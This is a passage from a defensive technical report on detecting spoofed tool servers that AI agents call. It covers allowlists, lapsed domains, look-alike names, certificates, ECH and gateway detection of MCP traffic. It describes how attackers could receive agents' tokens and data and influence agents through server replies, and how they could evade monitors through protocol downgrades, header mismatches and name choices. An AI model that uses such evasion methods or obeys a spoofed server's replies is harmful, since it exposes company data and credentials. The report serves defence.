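permitted_sources: [tool gateway]
usual_network: AS64500
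usual_country: US
domain_expires: 2027-03-14
next_review: 2027-01-15
```

The allowlist combines the hostname from `endpoint`, the login hosts and the permitted sources into a rule that only the gateway may contact these names. Each entry should be an exact hostname unless the vendor controls every name under the domain. The usual network and country are better used as context, so that if either changes, someone asks the internal owner about it without interrupting work.

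A local server needs a different record, with the package name, publisher, version and a hash of the code. The record should also list the outside hosts the server contacts, because a network monitor can compare only those connections with the allowlist.

A new allowlist will have gaps, so an organisation can run it in reporting mode at first, review the flagged destinations, and switch to blocking once most of the remaining alerts concern servers it doesn't want its agents to contact. Temporary approvals should have an end date, or a server that someone tested for a week may stay on the list for years.

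Microsoft describes its inventory as a "living catalog" and watches for drift, a growing difference between the approved setup and the real one. A company could look up every approved domain name each day and compare the resulting address's network and country with its records. It could check less often whether a domain's registration has changed or is about to expire. Each server's internal owner should periodically confirm that it is still needed.

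Such reviews matter because projects often become inactive without an announcement. Of the servers that Guo and colleagues judged valid, 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year. When a company removes a server from its allowlist, it should also delete that server from its agents' settings, or the agents may keep trying to call it.

### Does being outside make a server suspect?

The argument that a server is suspect because it is outside the boundary depends on three premises:

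1. The monitor has correctly determined that the server is outside.
2. Most honest servers that employees use are inside.
3. Spoofed servers are more likely than honest ones to be outside.

Rules about a server's region are the least reliable, because a proxy or tunnel can hide the server's real location. Rules about its name are more reliable, as long as the monitor can read the name. If tool calls must take a required path, the monitor has to detect when a direct connection carries a tool call.

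Whether the second premise is true depends on the organisation's choices. An American company that uses only large American vendors may find that nearly all its honest servers are in the United States, but a company that works with European vendors will not. Judging by Ox Security's data, about one in six listed hostnames would be outside the United States. For a name rule, the premise is true only if the inventory is nearly complete.

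The third premise can be put as a ratio:

$$
\text{strength of evidence} = \frac{P(\text{outside} \mid \text{spoofed})}{P(\text{outside} \mid \text{honest})}
$$

A ratio of 1 means that a server's location outside the United States is no evidence about whether it is spoofed. If 15.6% of honest servers are outside the United States, the same share as Ox Security's hostnames, the ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.156, or about 6.4, even if every spoofed server is abroad. With Censys's figure of about 60% abroad, the maximum is 1.7. None of these surveys measured where spoofed servers run, and an attacker can rent an American server as easily as anyone else, so the true ratio may be close to 1.

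An exact-name allowlist can work much better than a country blocklist, because a server at the attacker's own domain will almost always be outside it. If the allowlist is missing 2% of the honest servers that employees contact, the attacker's server is nearly 50 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. If it is missing half of them, the attacker's server is only about twice as likely to be flagged. A company therefore gains more from completing its allowlist than from adding countries to a blocklist.

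A company that approves servers slowly will have a low ratio, because employees will use many legitimate servers before anyone has reviewed them. It may still have good reason to block connections to unreviewed servers, since it doesn't know who will receive its data.

### An impostor on the same cloud

Suppose the genuine server is at tools.example.com, the attacker's copy is at tools.example.net, and both are behind Cloudflare. They have the same network operator, are probably listed in the same country, and may share an IP address. A rule that allows the genuine server by address or region will therefore usually allow the copy.

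An exact-name rule distinguishes the real server from the copy, unless Encrypted Client Hello hides the name from the monitor. Requiring traffic to go through the gateway would also block the copy if the gateway's catalogue doesn't include it. But if a laptop connects to the copy directly, the flow record will show a connection to Cloudflare, much like those from ordinary web browsing.

Contacting the unknown server may not show whether it is expected. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* reports that 94.6% of the servers on commercial hosting platforms required a login, and that automated security analysis could not examine 82.9% of the reachable servers. So an investigator without an account may be unable to list the server's tools. Even a matching list would prove little, since Censys found that 42.6% of the services it studied had exactly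 the same tool names as at least one other service. Many developers run copies of the same public code, and an attacker can too.

### An honest server that changes address

If the vendor moves tools.example.com from Amazon to another cloud, an address rule will block the server, even though its operator and purpose are the same. Amazon can then assign the old address to another customer, and if nobody updates the allowlist, the company will still allow traffic to that customer's machine.

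A name rule avoids both problems, but when a vendor moves its server, the change looks much like DNS tampering, because in both cases an approved name leads to a new address. An analyst can look up the name through an independent resolver and compare the answer with the one from the company's resolver. If they differ, someone may have interfered with the company's resolver, although large providers also give different answers in different places. If they match, the vendor may have moved the server, or an attacker may have taken over the account that manages the domain. The vendor can confirm a move, and the server's certificate gives further evidence.

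Cloud providers change addresses routinely, so alerting on every new address would produce many false alarms. Alerting only when the network operator differs from the one in the inventory would catch the move in this example and ignore most routine changes. It would miss an attacker who uses the vendor's usual cloud.

If the vendor changes its domain name as well, the company should treat the new name as a new application, because an attacker could also tell customers that the server has moved.

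### An approved domain that lapses

A small vendor may close down and stop paying for its domain while its customers' agents still have the address in their settings. After the registration expires and the registrar releases the name, anyone can buy it and point it to a new server. The buyer can also get a valid certificate, because certificate authorities normally check only that the applicant controls the domain.

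Ox Security found that 2.3% of the hostnames it checked, about 117, no longer resolved. Six of them were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year, so about one hostname in 850 was open to this attack. Most of the other unresolved hostnames were presumably on domains that still had an owner. The article doesn't report whether any agents were still calling the six servers.

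Each agent that still has the old address would send its requests to the buyer. The access tokens may be worthless if the vendor that issued them no longer exists, but the tool call arguments can still contain company data. The buyer also writes the replies, and can use them to try to influence what the agent does next.

A name rule will let this traffic through because the name is on the list. A required path will also let it through because the gateway still has the server in its catalogue. An address or region rule might catch the change if the buyer uses a different network or country, but the buyer can easily keep the same ones.

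The organisation has its best chance to catch an abandoned domain before someone else buys it. The domain often stops resolving for a while, and the resolver's log will then contain failed lookups for an approved server. The organisation can suspend the server's entry after several days of failures and require a new review before restoring it. This will miss a domain that never stops resolving, for example because the registrar displays advertisements on it after it expires. Checking the registration record can catch this case, because a domain bought after its release has a new creation date.

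### Abandoned GitHub accounts

GitHub account names can pass to strangers in a similar way. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links in the four index registries. For 212 of them (15.37%), the GitHub account no longer existed, and the researchers judged that anyone could register its name. An attacker could then recreate the missing repository, and the registry's old entry would lead users to the attacker's code under the original maintainer's name.

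The researchers found another 304 accounts that developers had renamed. GitHub redirects the old account name to the new one, but the redirect ends if someone else registers the old name and creates a repository with the same name as the original. In 139 cases, the same server also had a registry entry under the developer's new account, so users could choose between a current link and one that an attacker might take over.

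These are counts of opportunities from mid-2025, and Li and Gao do not report that anyone used them. The count of deleted accounts may be slightly high because they treated an account as available if GitHub reported that it didn't exist, even though GitHub holds a deleted name for 90 days before releasing it.

A domain allowlist gives no protection here, because the download comes from GitHub before and after the takeover. With TLS inspection, a gateway could log the account and repository names, but those would be unchanged too. The company could detect the substitution by comparing the downloaded code's hash with the one in its inventory.

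## Checking a server's name, address and certificate

An allowlist can flag a connection to an unlisted server, but it can't distinguish an attacker's copy from a vendor's server that nobody has reviewed yet. It also raises no alert when an approved name leads to the wrong machine. An analyst can investigate both cases before reading any tool calls by checking the server's name, address and certificate, and how the client and server set up encryption. Legitimate servers sometimes trigger each of these checks too, so the analyst also has to know the ordinary explanations.

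### Similarity to an approved name

Edit distance measures how close two names are. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. Let $d(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of one name and the first $j$ characters of the other. Then $d(i,0)=i$, $d(0,j)=j$, and

$$
d(i,j)=\min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+c\,\}
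$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two current characters are the same and 1 if they differ. The three terms stand for deleting a character, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one.

Suppose a company has approved example.com and an attacker registers exarnple.com, in which "r" and "n" together look like "m". Both names begin with "exa" and end with "ple.com". Shared beginnings and endings don't affect the distance, so only "m" and "rn" remain to compare:

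| | (nothing) | r | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| m | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the answer, 2: replace "m" with "r", then insert "n".

A monitor can calculate the edit distance from every unlisted name to every approved one and move an alert up the queue if the distance is 1 or 2. It should compare only the part of the name that someone has to register, because the owner can put anything in front of it. For example, the owner of attacker.test could call a server tools.example.com.attacker.test, which a hurried reader might take for the vendor's. The monitor can catch this with a separate search for approved names inside longer ones.

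Short names cause false alarms. For example, box.com and fox.com belong to unrelated companies but have an edit distance of 1. A vendor may also own several similar domains, such as ones for different countries. A threshold below 4 would miss example-mcp.com, which is at distance 4 from example.com and would probably fool more people than a misspelling. DNS logs contain names with non-Latin letters in an encoded form that begins with "xn--", so the monitor has to decode them and replace look-alike letters before comparing them.

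A large distance between domain names doesn't show that a server is genuine, because an attacker who relies on a false label in the agent's settings, as in the PayPal example, doesn't need a similar domain.

### Age of the domain

Most registries publish each domain's registration date, and a monitor can look it up automatically. Attackers often use new domains because their old ones end up on blocklists. But new companies and products also use new domains, and MCP is recent, so many legitimate tool servers will have recently registered domains.

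An old domain is weak evidence that a server is legitimate. An attacker can buy one from its owner and keep the original creation date, which would reset if the domain lapsed and someone registered it again. On a shared hosting platform, anyone can create a new name in minutes under a domain that is many years old.

The company's own DNS log also shows when any of its machines first looked up the server's full name. Checking this date works for new names under old domains. It also flags every legitimate tool on the day an employee first tries it, so it is more useful for sorting alerts than for raising them.

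### A new address or network operator

An approved name can lead to a new network operator for legitimate reasons. The vendor may have moved its server to another cloud, put it behind a content delivery network (a company that answers requests for many sites from machines around the world), or switched to a backup site during an outage.

A monitor can also record each approved domain's name servers, the machines that hold its DNS records. An attacker who takes over the vendor's account at its registrar can point the domain to other name servers and then control all its DNS records. Vendors change DNS providers much less often than they change addresses, so this check should produce fewer false alarms.

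An unchanged address doesn't prove that the connection reached the right machine. Network operators tell each other which addresses they can reach, and an attacker who falsely announces the vendor's addresses can receive traffic meant for the vendor. The DNS log and flow records would still show the usual address.

### A server name and address that don't match

A passive sensor can check whether the company's DNS resolver recently returned the connection's destination address for the name in the TLS handshake, the Server Name Indication (SNI). If it did not, someone may have edited the machine's hosts file, or malware may have put a trusted name in the SNI while connecting elsewhere. Malware can do this because the client chooses the SNI and the server can ignore it.

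For most spoofed tool servers, the SNI is fairly trustworthy because the agent has a legitimate client that is configured with the wrong destination and puts the configured name into the handshake. But a fake local server that runs malware, like the MIOU packages, can put any name in the SNI.

Mismatches have many harmless causes. The client may have used another resolver or a VPN, or cached an old address. Comparing with an outside resolver produces more mismatches than comparing with the company's own log, because large providers vary their answers.

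However, comparing connections with the company's own log won't reveal spoofing if an attacker has tampered with the resolver, because the log will contain the same false address that the client connects to. Detecting the false address then requires an independent lookup.

### What a valid certificate proves

A certificate authority issues a certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The authority might ask the applicant to put a random value in a DNS record or in a file on the web server. Free services do this automatically within minutes.

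When a client connects, it checks four things:

1. A certificate authority that the client trusts has signed the certificate, directly or through a chain of other certificates.
2. The certificate contains the name the client asked for.
3. The current date falls within the certificate's period of validity.
4. The server holds the matching private key, which it proves by signing the handshake.

If all four checks succeed, the client has reached someone who controlled the domain when the authority issued the certificate, or someone who has obtained the private key. The client doesn't know whether that person works for the company the name suggests. The attacker controls exarnple.com, so an authority will issue a certificate for it and the agent's client will accept it. Some certificates also contain a legal company name, but clients don't normally compare it with anything, and companies in different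 places can have the same name.

If an attacker tampers with DNS so that the company's resolver returns a false address for tools.example.com, the client still requires a valid certificate for that name. The attacker fails the certificate authority's check because the authority uses its own resolvers, which still find the vendor's server. Authorities must now repeat that check from several places on the internet, which makes it harder to deceive them by tampering with one network. Without a valid certificate, the handshake fails and the client never sends the tool call or the access token.

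An attacker who takes over the vendor's DNS account can change the record for everyone, including the certificate authority, and then get a valid certificate. Ordinary certificate validation therefore stops most local tampering but not this attack. It gives no protection if a developer has turned off certificate checks in the client, as people sometimes do to get past an error message.

A TLS inspection gateway performs this check in place of the client. If an administrator configures the gateway to accept invalid certificates, every agent behind it loses this protection and cannot detect the loss.

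A failed handshake is useful evidence of a spoofed server. Under TLS 1.3 the client's error message is encrypted, but flow records may show several short connections to a new address with very little data from the client. An expired certificate on a legitimate server produces the same pattern.

### Certificate issuer, age and public logs

If the company has no TLS inspection gateway to record certificates, an analyst can connect to the suspect address and request the same server name to see its certificate. However, the attacker may notice the connection, and can send the analyst a different certificate from the one the agent received.

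If a known server's certificate comes from an unfamiliar authority or was issued that morning, the server may have a new operator. More often, the vendor has moved to a hosting company that uses a different authority, or its software has renewed the certificate on schedule. Industry rules have limited new public certificates to a lifetime of 200 days since March 2026, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029, so recently issued certificates will become even more common.

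Certificates are also replaced in large batches without an attack. Ristić (2026), in *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, reports that a software flaw at the certificate authority SSL.com left out one of the required locations when checking who controlled a domain. The flaw affected about 1.77 million certificates, and SSL.com revoked them all within 24 hours. A monitor that treated every unscheduled replacement as suspicious could have raised an alert for any of those sites.

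The company can also consult Certificate Transparency logs, which are public, append-only lists of certificates. Chrome and Safari reject a publicly trusted certificate without proof that its issuer has submitted it to such logs, so certificate authorities submit nearly all of them. Most other software, probably including many agents' clients, doesn't check for this proof.

A company can search the logs for new certificates for its approved names, which might reveal that someone has taken over a vendor's domain, but routine renewals will match too. It can also search for new names that resemble approved ones and may find exarnple.com before any agent connects to it. The results will include names that belong to vendors' test systems and unrelated companies.

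Certificate logs have gaps. A certificate for `*.example.com` covers every name one level below example.com without listing any of them, so the logs may never show the hostname of an attacker's server on a shared hosting platform. An entry gives the name, issuer and date, but normally not the person who runs the server.

### Certificate pinning

Pinning means that a client or gateway stores the public key it expects from a server, usually as a hash, and rejects any other key, even one with a valid certificate. If an attacker takes over the vendor's DNS account and gets a new certificate, the key will be different and the connection will fail.

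A certificate pin for tools.example.com has no effect on a connection to tools.exarnple.com, because the client looks up pins by name. Pinning protects against a look-alike name only if the client refuses all servers without a pin, which makes the list of pins an allowlist with an added certificate check.

Pins need regular maintenance. If the vendor changes its key without warning, every pinned client stops working until someone updates it. The vendor can keep the same key when it renews the certificate, or announce a backup key in advance, but many public tool servers use hosting companies that replace keys automatically. Pinning the certificate authority instead of the server's key requires fewer updates, but the client then also accepts a certificate that an attacker got from the same authority.

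Pinning in the client also conflicts with TLS inspection, because the client receives the gateway's key and rejects it. The company can move the pins to the gateway, which receives the server's own key. If the gateway only reports a changed key and doesn't block the connection, a missed pin update causes an alert rather than an outage. Pinning is easiest to maintain for servers the company runs itself.

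### Mutual TLS

In ordinary TLS only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. Mutual TLS is one way to provide the mutual authentication that Shen and colleagues recommend against impersonation.

If a company runs a private certificate authority, issues certificates only to its own tool servers and makes its agents trust no other authority for tool calls, a server at a look-alike domain can't present a certificate the agents will accept. A client certificate alone doesn't stop an agent from calling a spoofed server, because the attacker can accept any client certificate or never ask for one.

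The client's certificate helps against an impostor that relays calls to the genuine server. The client signs the messages of a single handshake, so the impostor can't reuse the signature to log in elsewhere. A company can also bind access tokens to the client's certificate. The genuine server then rejects a stolen token from anyone without the client's private key.

Mutual TLS requires the company to issue, renew and revoke a certificate for every agent or machine. A TLS inspection gateway can't pass on the client's proof of identity, so it needs its own certificate to connect to the server. Public tool servers may not support client certificates. Mutual TLS therefore suits a company's internal servers, and the link between its gateway and those servers, better than tools that employees find on the internet.

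### TLS fingerprints

Two common methods compute a TLS fingerprint from the ClientHello. The older one, JA3, hashes the protocol version, ciphers, extensions and two other settings in the order the client lists them. Chrome now shuffles its TLS extensions, so one copy of Chrome can produce many JA3 values.

JA4 sorts the client's ciphers and extensions before hashing them, so the fingerprint stays the same if the client reorders them. The first part of the fingerprint is readable. In `t13d1516h2`, "t" stands for TCP, "13" for TLS 1.3 and "d" for a handshake that contains a server name. "15" and "16" are the numbers of ciphers and extensions the client offers, and "h2" means that it prefers the web protocol HTTP/2.

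Fingerprints identify software, not its owner. Sohail's test client used httpx, a common Python library for web requests. Any program using the same version of httpx with the same settings would probably have the same fingerprint, whether it was an agent, a backup script or malware. Updating the library can change the fingerprint, so a new fingerprint on a developer's machine usually means a software update.

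In one of Sohail's traffic profiles, the client sent a Chrome or Safari User-Agent string in its HTTP headers. That string isn't part of the TLS handshake, so it can't change the TLS fingerprint. A company with TLS inspection could compare the two and notice a Python program sending Chrome's User-Agent string.

The server-side forms, JA3S and JA4S, summarise the ServerHello. They reveal little about a tool server under TLS 1.3, because the server sends most of its choices in the encrypted part of the handshake. The ServerHello also depends on what the client offered, so an analyst should compare only replies to the same client software. JARM, an active method, sends a server ten unusual ClientHellos and hashes the replies. It distinguishes server software better, but two servers behind Cloudflare may have the same value because Cloudflare's machines answer for both.

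An agent uses the same client to connect to genuine and spoofed servers, so the client's fingerprint will normally be the same for both. If the server's fingerprint changes for a known name, that might indicate an impostor, or the vendor may have updated its web server.

### Encrypted Client Hello in 2026

Several of these checks need a readable server name, which Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) can hide. The major browsers already supported ECH when the standard was published in March 2026, though Safari had it switched off by default.

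Cloudflare provides almost all server-side support for Encrypted Client Hello (ECH). For *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains and found ECH on about 1.1 million (8.2%) in February 2025. Cloudflare handled 99.99% of those. In April 2026, Ristić still described Cloudflare as the only company that had deployed ECH on servers.

Other operators now have the software they need to support Encrypted Client Hello (ECH). OpenSSL (2026) announced support in version 4.0 of its encryption library, which most web servers use, and NGINX added it to its web server in version 1.29.4. Ristić expects OpenSSL 4.0 to take some years to reach operating systems. Android Developers' *Adopting Encrypted Client Hello (ECH)* explains that Android 17 supports ECH by default if an app's networking library does. The technology site Notebookcheck adds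 that apps still built for Android 16 get no protection, even on a new phone.

Agents may be slower to adopt ECH than browsers. Hajda and colleagues list client support in Go's standard libraries and in Rustls, a Rust library. Python programs usually depend on OpenSSL, and OpenSSL 4.0 hides the name only for applications that use the new feature. Tool servers could support ECH early, though, since most of the reachable servers in the registry sample described above were on Cloudflare's network. Nobody seems to have measured how many tool calls use ECH.

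When ECH works, a passive sensor can't see the server's name, so it can't check the name's similarity to others, the domain's age or whether the address matches. It also can't see the handshake's list of application protocols. It can still see the address, the network operator and the fingerprint of the outer ClientHello. The sensor can't read certificates on these connections either, because Rescorla and colleagues forbid a client that uses ECH from offering TLS 1.2, and TLS 1.3 already encrypts certificates.

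A server with its own address gains little from ECH, because the address still identifies it. Incomplete ECH deployment also exposes some server names. Hajda and colleagues tested 150,778 domains that advertised ECH. On 5,207 of them, ECH worked for at least one request but never for certain subdomains. The third most common of these subdomains was `api`, and a tool server might well use a name like that.

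A handshake can include the ECH extension without hiding a server name. Browsers add a dummy version to ordinary connections so that network equipment can't block ECH without breaking much of the web. Firefox's statistics included over 60 billion handshakes a day with the dummy extension and about 180 million with the real one.

A better sign is the outer name, which for Cloudflare is cloudflare-ech.com. A company can block connections with that name, but this cuts off every site that uses ECH through Cloudflare. Outer names can also mislead. Hajda and colleagues found google.com as the outer name in eight configurations on Amazon's network in Tokyo and three at the German hosting company Hetzner in Helsinki. A monitor that relied on the outer name would report traffic to Google at an address that isn't Google's.

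A company that needs the names can prevent ECH at its resolver. A client normally gets the server's ECH key from DNS. If the resolver removes the key, the client uses an ordinary handshake with a readable name. DNSSEC, which signs DNS records, could reveal the removal, but only 15 of the 1.1 million ECH records had signatures. The method fails if the client uses an outside resolver, so the company also has to block those.

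A gateway with TLS inspection can also recover the name without supporting ECH. It ignores the encrypted part and uses its own certificate to answer as the server named in the unencrypted outer part. A managed client trusts that certificate, so it treats ECH as switched off by the server and retries with the real name in plain text. An attacker can't force this retry with a certificate the client doesn't trust.

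### Three connections compared

Suppose an agent makes three connections. The first goes to the vendor's real server at tools.example.com. The second goes to tools.exarnple.com, which an attacker registered nine days ago. The third uses the correct name, but an attacker has tampered with the company's resolver so that it returns the address of the attacker's machine. That machine has only a self-signed certificate, one signed by its own operator.

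In the table, a dash means that the check raises no alert.

| Check | Real server | Look-alike domain | Tampered DNS record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | – | Alert: not listed | – |
| Distance to nearest approved domain | – (0) | Alert: 2 | – (0) |
| Age of domain | – (11 years) | Alert: 9 days | – (11 years) |
| First lookup in the company's DNS log | – (14 months ago) | Alert: today | – (14 months ago) |
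| Network operator | – (AS64500, as recorded) | No earlier record | Alert: AS64501, not AS64500 |
| Name and address against the company's DNS log | – | – | – |
| Name and address against an independent resolver | – | – | Alert: different address |
| Certificate validation | – | – | Alert: untrusted issuer |
| Issuer and age of certificate | – (usual issuer, 40 days) | Alert: 9 days | Alert: self-signed today |
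| Public certificate logs | – (regular renewals) | Alert: first entry 9 days ago | – (no unexpected entry) |
| Pinned key | – | No pin for this name | Alert: different key |
| Client fingerprint | – | – | – |
| Server fingerprint | – | No earlier record | – (common server software) |

The look-alike domain triggers six alerts, but four of them fire because the domain is new, so together they are weaker evidence of spoofing than four independent alerts would be. An honest start-up's server would trigger those four and the allowlist alert too. Only the edit-distance alert points specifically to an imitation, and the attacker could have avoided it by choosing a less similar name.

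The tampered record triggers five alerts, but a passive sensor could help only with the checks on the operator and the address. The certificate checks need a gateway or a test connection. If the client checks certificates, this attack is the less dangerous of the two, because the client ends the connection before it sends anything. With the look-alike domain, the handshake succeeds and the agent sends its access token and data. Reviewing alerts afterwards would be too late to prevent this, so a company has to block the unlisted name in advance.

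If the attacker had taken over the vendor's DNS account instead of tampering with the resolver, the independent resolver would give the same false address and the certificate would be valid. The remaining signs would be the change of network operator, a new entry in the certificate logs and the different key. If the attacker also rented a server from the vendor's usual cloud provider and used the vendor's usual certificate authority, the only signs would be the different key and a log entry that looks like a routine renewal.

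ECH would affect detection of the look-alike most. If the real server and the look-alike were both behind Cloudflare and the client used ECH, a passive sensor would record cloudflare-ech.com and a Cloudflare address for each. The company's DNS log would still contain the two different names if the agent's machine used the company's resolver.

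## Recognising tool calls in web traffic

An unknown destination matters more if the connection carries tool calls, because an agent may be sending it credentials and company data. Most unlisted names in a company's DNS log belong to ordinary websites, and a server's name, address and certificate don't show whether an agent is using it as a tool server. A gateway with TLS inspection can look for signs of MCP in the request itself, but some of these signs also appear in unrelated traffic, and some appear only in newer versions of the protocol.

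### "mcp" in the hostname or path

The simplest method is to search for web addresses that look like MCP endpoints. Cloudflare's *Detect MCP traffic in Gateway logs*, a customer tutorial, contains a query that finds every request with `mcp` in the hostname, or with `/mcp` or `/sse` in the path. The query can cover up to 30 days of past logs, so an administrator can find servers that agents were calling before anyone looked for them. Searching for hostnames also works without decrypting the traffic.

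The search misses tool servers with ordinary addresses such as `tools.example.com/api`, which Gerstenhaber and Johnson write are not uncommon. It can also match unrelated services. They have seen some with "mcp" in their names, though they consider this unlikely, and the pattern `/sse` can match any service that streams Server-Sent Events from a path of that name.

An attacker chooses the spoofed server's address, so they can easily avoid all three patterns. However, an attacker who wants people to trust the address may prefer a name like example-mcp.com, which the search would find.

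### Method names in the request body

Once a gateway has decrypted a request, it can search the body for MCP's method names. Cloudflare's tutorial does this with data loss prevention (DLP), a feature that companies normally use to find confidential text in outgoing requests. It lists ten search patterns, including this one:

```text
"method"\s{0,5}:\s{0,5}"tools/call"
```

The pattern matches a JSON field called `method` with the value `tools/call` and allows up to five spaces on either side of the colon. It finds tool calls at any address and from clients of any MCP version.

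Cloudflare's DLP scans only POST requests, and only the first 1,024 bytes of each body. JSON fields can come in any order, so a client that writes long arguments before the method name could push the name past that limit. The patterns also fit older versions of MCP better than the current one. They don't include `server/discover`, which newer clients may send first, and the pattern for the protocol version doesn't match the longer field name that clients now use.

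The pattern for `initialize` is the most likely to produce false hits, because that is a common method name. The Language Server Protocol, which code editors use, has a JSON-RPC method with the same name, although its messages rarely cross the web. A gateway can reduce false hits by requiring an MCP version number in the same message. A developer who uploads a text file containing an example MCP request could still trigger a match.

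The tutorial's sample code needs correcting before use. It applies `luhn`, a checksum test for payment card numbers, to every pattern, but text such as `tools/call` contains no digits to test. The request that should create the DLP profile sends the blocking rule instead.

### The protocol version header

The `MCP-Protocol-Version` header is more specific than a web address, but older clients don't send it with their first message. That message could look like this:

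```http
POST /api HTTP/1.1
Host: tools.example.com
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "initialize",
  "params": {
    "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
    "capabilities": {},
    "clientInfo": { "name": "ExampleAgent", "version": "1.0.0" }
  }
}
```

The `Accept` line is only a weak hint, because clients of other streaming services may list the same two formats. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025), from the specification of November 25, 2025, requires the version header only on "all subsequent requests", the same rule that applied when the header was introduced on June 18, 2025. But the current version of the specification requires it on every POST.

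| Specification | `MCP-Protocol-Version` | `Mcp-Method` | `Mcp-Name` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 and 2025-03-26 | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
| 2025-06-18 and 2025-11-25 | Every request after `initialize` | Not defined | Not defined |
| 2026-07-28 | Every POST | Every request | Only `tools/call`, `resources/read` and `prompts/get` |

Gerstenhaber and Johnson treat the header as strong evidence of MCP, because few other programs have a reason to send one with this name. They don't treat its absence as evidence against MCP, because a server that still supports the oldest clients may accept requests without it. A search for the header can therefore miss those clients' tool calls completely. The header shows that the client is trying to use MCP, even if the server doesn't support it, so a mistyped address in an agent's settings can produce a hit on an ordinary website.

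This helps with spoofed servers, because the agent's own client writes the header and the attacker can't remove it. The attacker's server can, however, try to move the client to an older version:

1. A client that supports both old and new versions sends a request in the current form, with the header.
2. The server returns an error with an empty body, as an outdated server might.
3. The client falls back to `initialize`, and the server selects a version from before June 2025, if the client still supports one.
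4. The client may then send its tool calls without the header.

A gateway that checks every request has seen the header by step 2 and can identify the server. A client that supports only older versions starts at `initialize`, and the attacker might then be able to keep the header out of the whole exchange. Some clients may send the header anyway, and the body patterns would still match.

### The method and tool name headers

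The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers show what the client is asking the server to do. The Model Context Protocol specification requires `Mcp-Name` for only three methods, although the announcement of the July version stated that requests must include both headers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A detection rule that required both would miss `tools/list` requests, which an agent usually sends before its first tool call.

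The two headers are most useful for deciding which alerts to investigate first. If an agent has sent only `tools/list` to an unknown server, it has requested a list of the server's tools. If it has sent `tools/call`, it has probably also sent company data as arguments. Either request may contain an access token.

The headers also make gateway rules easier to write. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, reports that in most cases it had seen, companies never wrote rules that depended on the request body. Companies can now limit calls to a particular tool with an ordinary header rule.

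However, a gateway can't assume that the headers match the body. A genuine server must reject a request if they differ, but an attacker's server can accept it. A legitimate client sends matching values, so the risk comes mainly from malware that writes its own requests. The malware could put `tools/list` in the header and `tools/call` in the body, and a gateway that read only the header would log the tool call as a request to list tools. A gateway that blocks particular tools should therefore compare the header with the body itself.

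The specification recommends that gateways with rules based on these headers reject requests from older versions, because older servers don't check that the headers match the request body. This would probably block a lot of legitimate work while many clients are still moving to the new version.

A smaller problem is that some tool names are encoded. If a name contains characters outside plain ASCII, such as accented letters, the client encodes it in Base64 and puts the result between the markers `=?base64?` and `?=`. The gateway has to decode the name before comparing it with a blocklist. The operator of a spoofed server chooses its tool names, so they could use such characters to get a name past a gateway that skips this step.

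### Cloudflare's detector and portal rule

In August 2026, Cloudflare added automatic MCP detection to its gateway. The gateway sets `experimental.is_mcp` to true or false for each request it decrypts, and administrators can use this value in their rules. A dashboard lists the MCP servers that employees' agents contact, the number of requests to each and the users responsible. It also shows which servers receive the most traffic outside the approved portal, which gives investigators a list of possible shadow or spoofed servers.

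Cloudflare's descriptions of the detector differ. Gerstenhaber and Johnson write that the value is true when the gateway finds the `MCP-Protocol-Version` header. Cloudflare's *Gateway* (2026), the product's changelog, says that detection uses "protocol-specific headers and payload characteristics". If the gateway checks only the header, it will miss an older client's `initialize` message. A customer could test this by sending such a message through the gateway and checking the log. The changelog describes the feature as a beta that may still change.

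Gerstenhaber and Johnson give this rule for blocking MCP traffic that doesn't arrive through the company's portal:

```text
experimental.is_mcp == true and not traffic.onramp in ("mcp_portal")
Action: Block
```

`traffic.onramp` is the route a request took to Cloudflare. If an agent on an employee's laptop calls an attacker's server directly, the request doesn't have the portal's label, and the gateway blocks it like any other direct tool call it detects.

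If the detector misses the `initialize` message, the block will come one request late for older clients. That message contains no tool arguments, but it may contain an access token, which the attacker would then have.

The portal's requests carry the label only when they pass through the gateway, and an administrator has to turn on this routing in the portal's settings (Cloudflare, 2026). The laptop's own connection to the portal is also MCP traffic that doesn't come from the portal, and the published rule has no exception for it, so an administrator should test the rule before using it to block anything. The changelog calls the route field `net.onramp.type`, not `traffic.onramp`.

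Sorting traffic by route is safer than sorting it by hostname, as Cloudflare's tutorial does. The tutorial's script counts a request as portal traffic if an approved portal's name appears anywhere in the hostname, so it would label an attacker's server at mcp.yourcompany.com.attacker.test as low risk.

Cloudflare, which sells this gateway, has not published error rates for the detector. Lane (2026), in *The Network Learned to See Agent Traffic, and It Learned by Guessing*, argues that the gateway's classification of traffic is a guess, and that every rule based on it inherits its errors. A missed tool call leaves a shadow server undiscovered, and a false hit blocks a service that merely resembles an agent. Lane expects it to take two years to learn how common each error is. "Guessing" describes searches of addresses and bodies better than it describes checks of the version header, which the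 client sends to declare which protocol it is using. But nobody outside Cloudflare appears to have measured how many clients omit the header.

The detector can't find calls to a local server, but the gateway can sometimes identify the server's package when a developer downloads it. Since August 13, 2026, Cloudflare's gateway has extracted package names and versions from npm and six other package systems. A company could use these details to block `mcp-server-github`, the look-alike package described earlier. Extracting them also requires TLS inspection.

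### Five requests compared

The table shows how each method handles five requests. The gateway decrypts all but the last. The body search uses Cloudflare's patterns without the checksum test.

| Request | "mcp" in hostname or path | Method name in body | `MCP-Protocol-Version` | `Mcp-Method` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call to mcp.example.com/mcp, July 2026 version | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Tool call to tools.example.com/api, November 2025 version | Miss | Hit | Hit | Miss |
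| Older client's `initialize` message to tools.example.com/api | Miss | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| Registration form sent to mcp-exams.example.org, an unrelated service | False hit | No hit, correctly | No hit, correctly | No hit, correctly |
| Tool call to tools.example.com/api without decryption | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |

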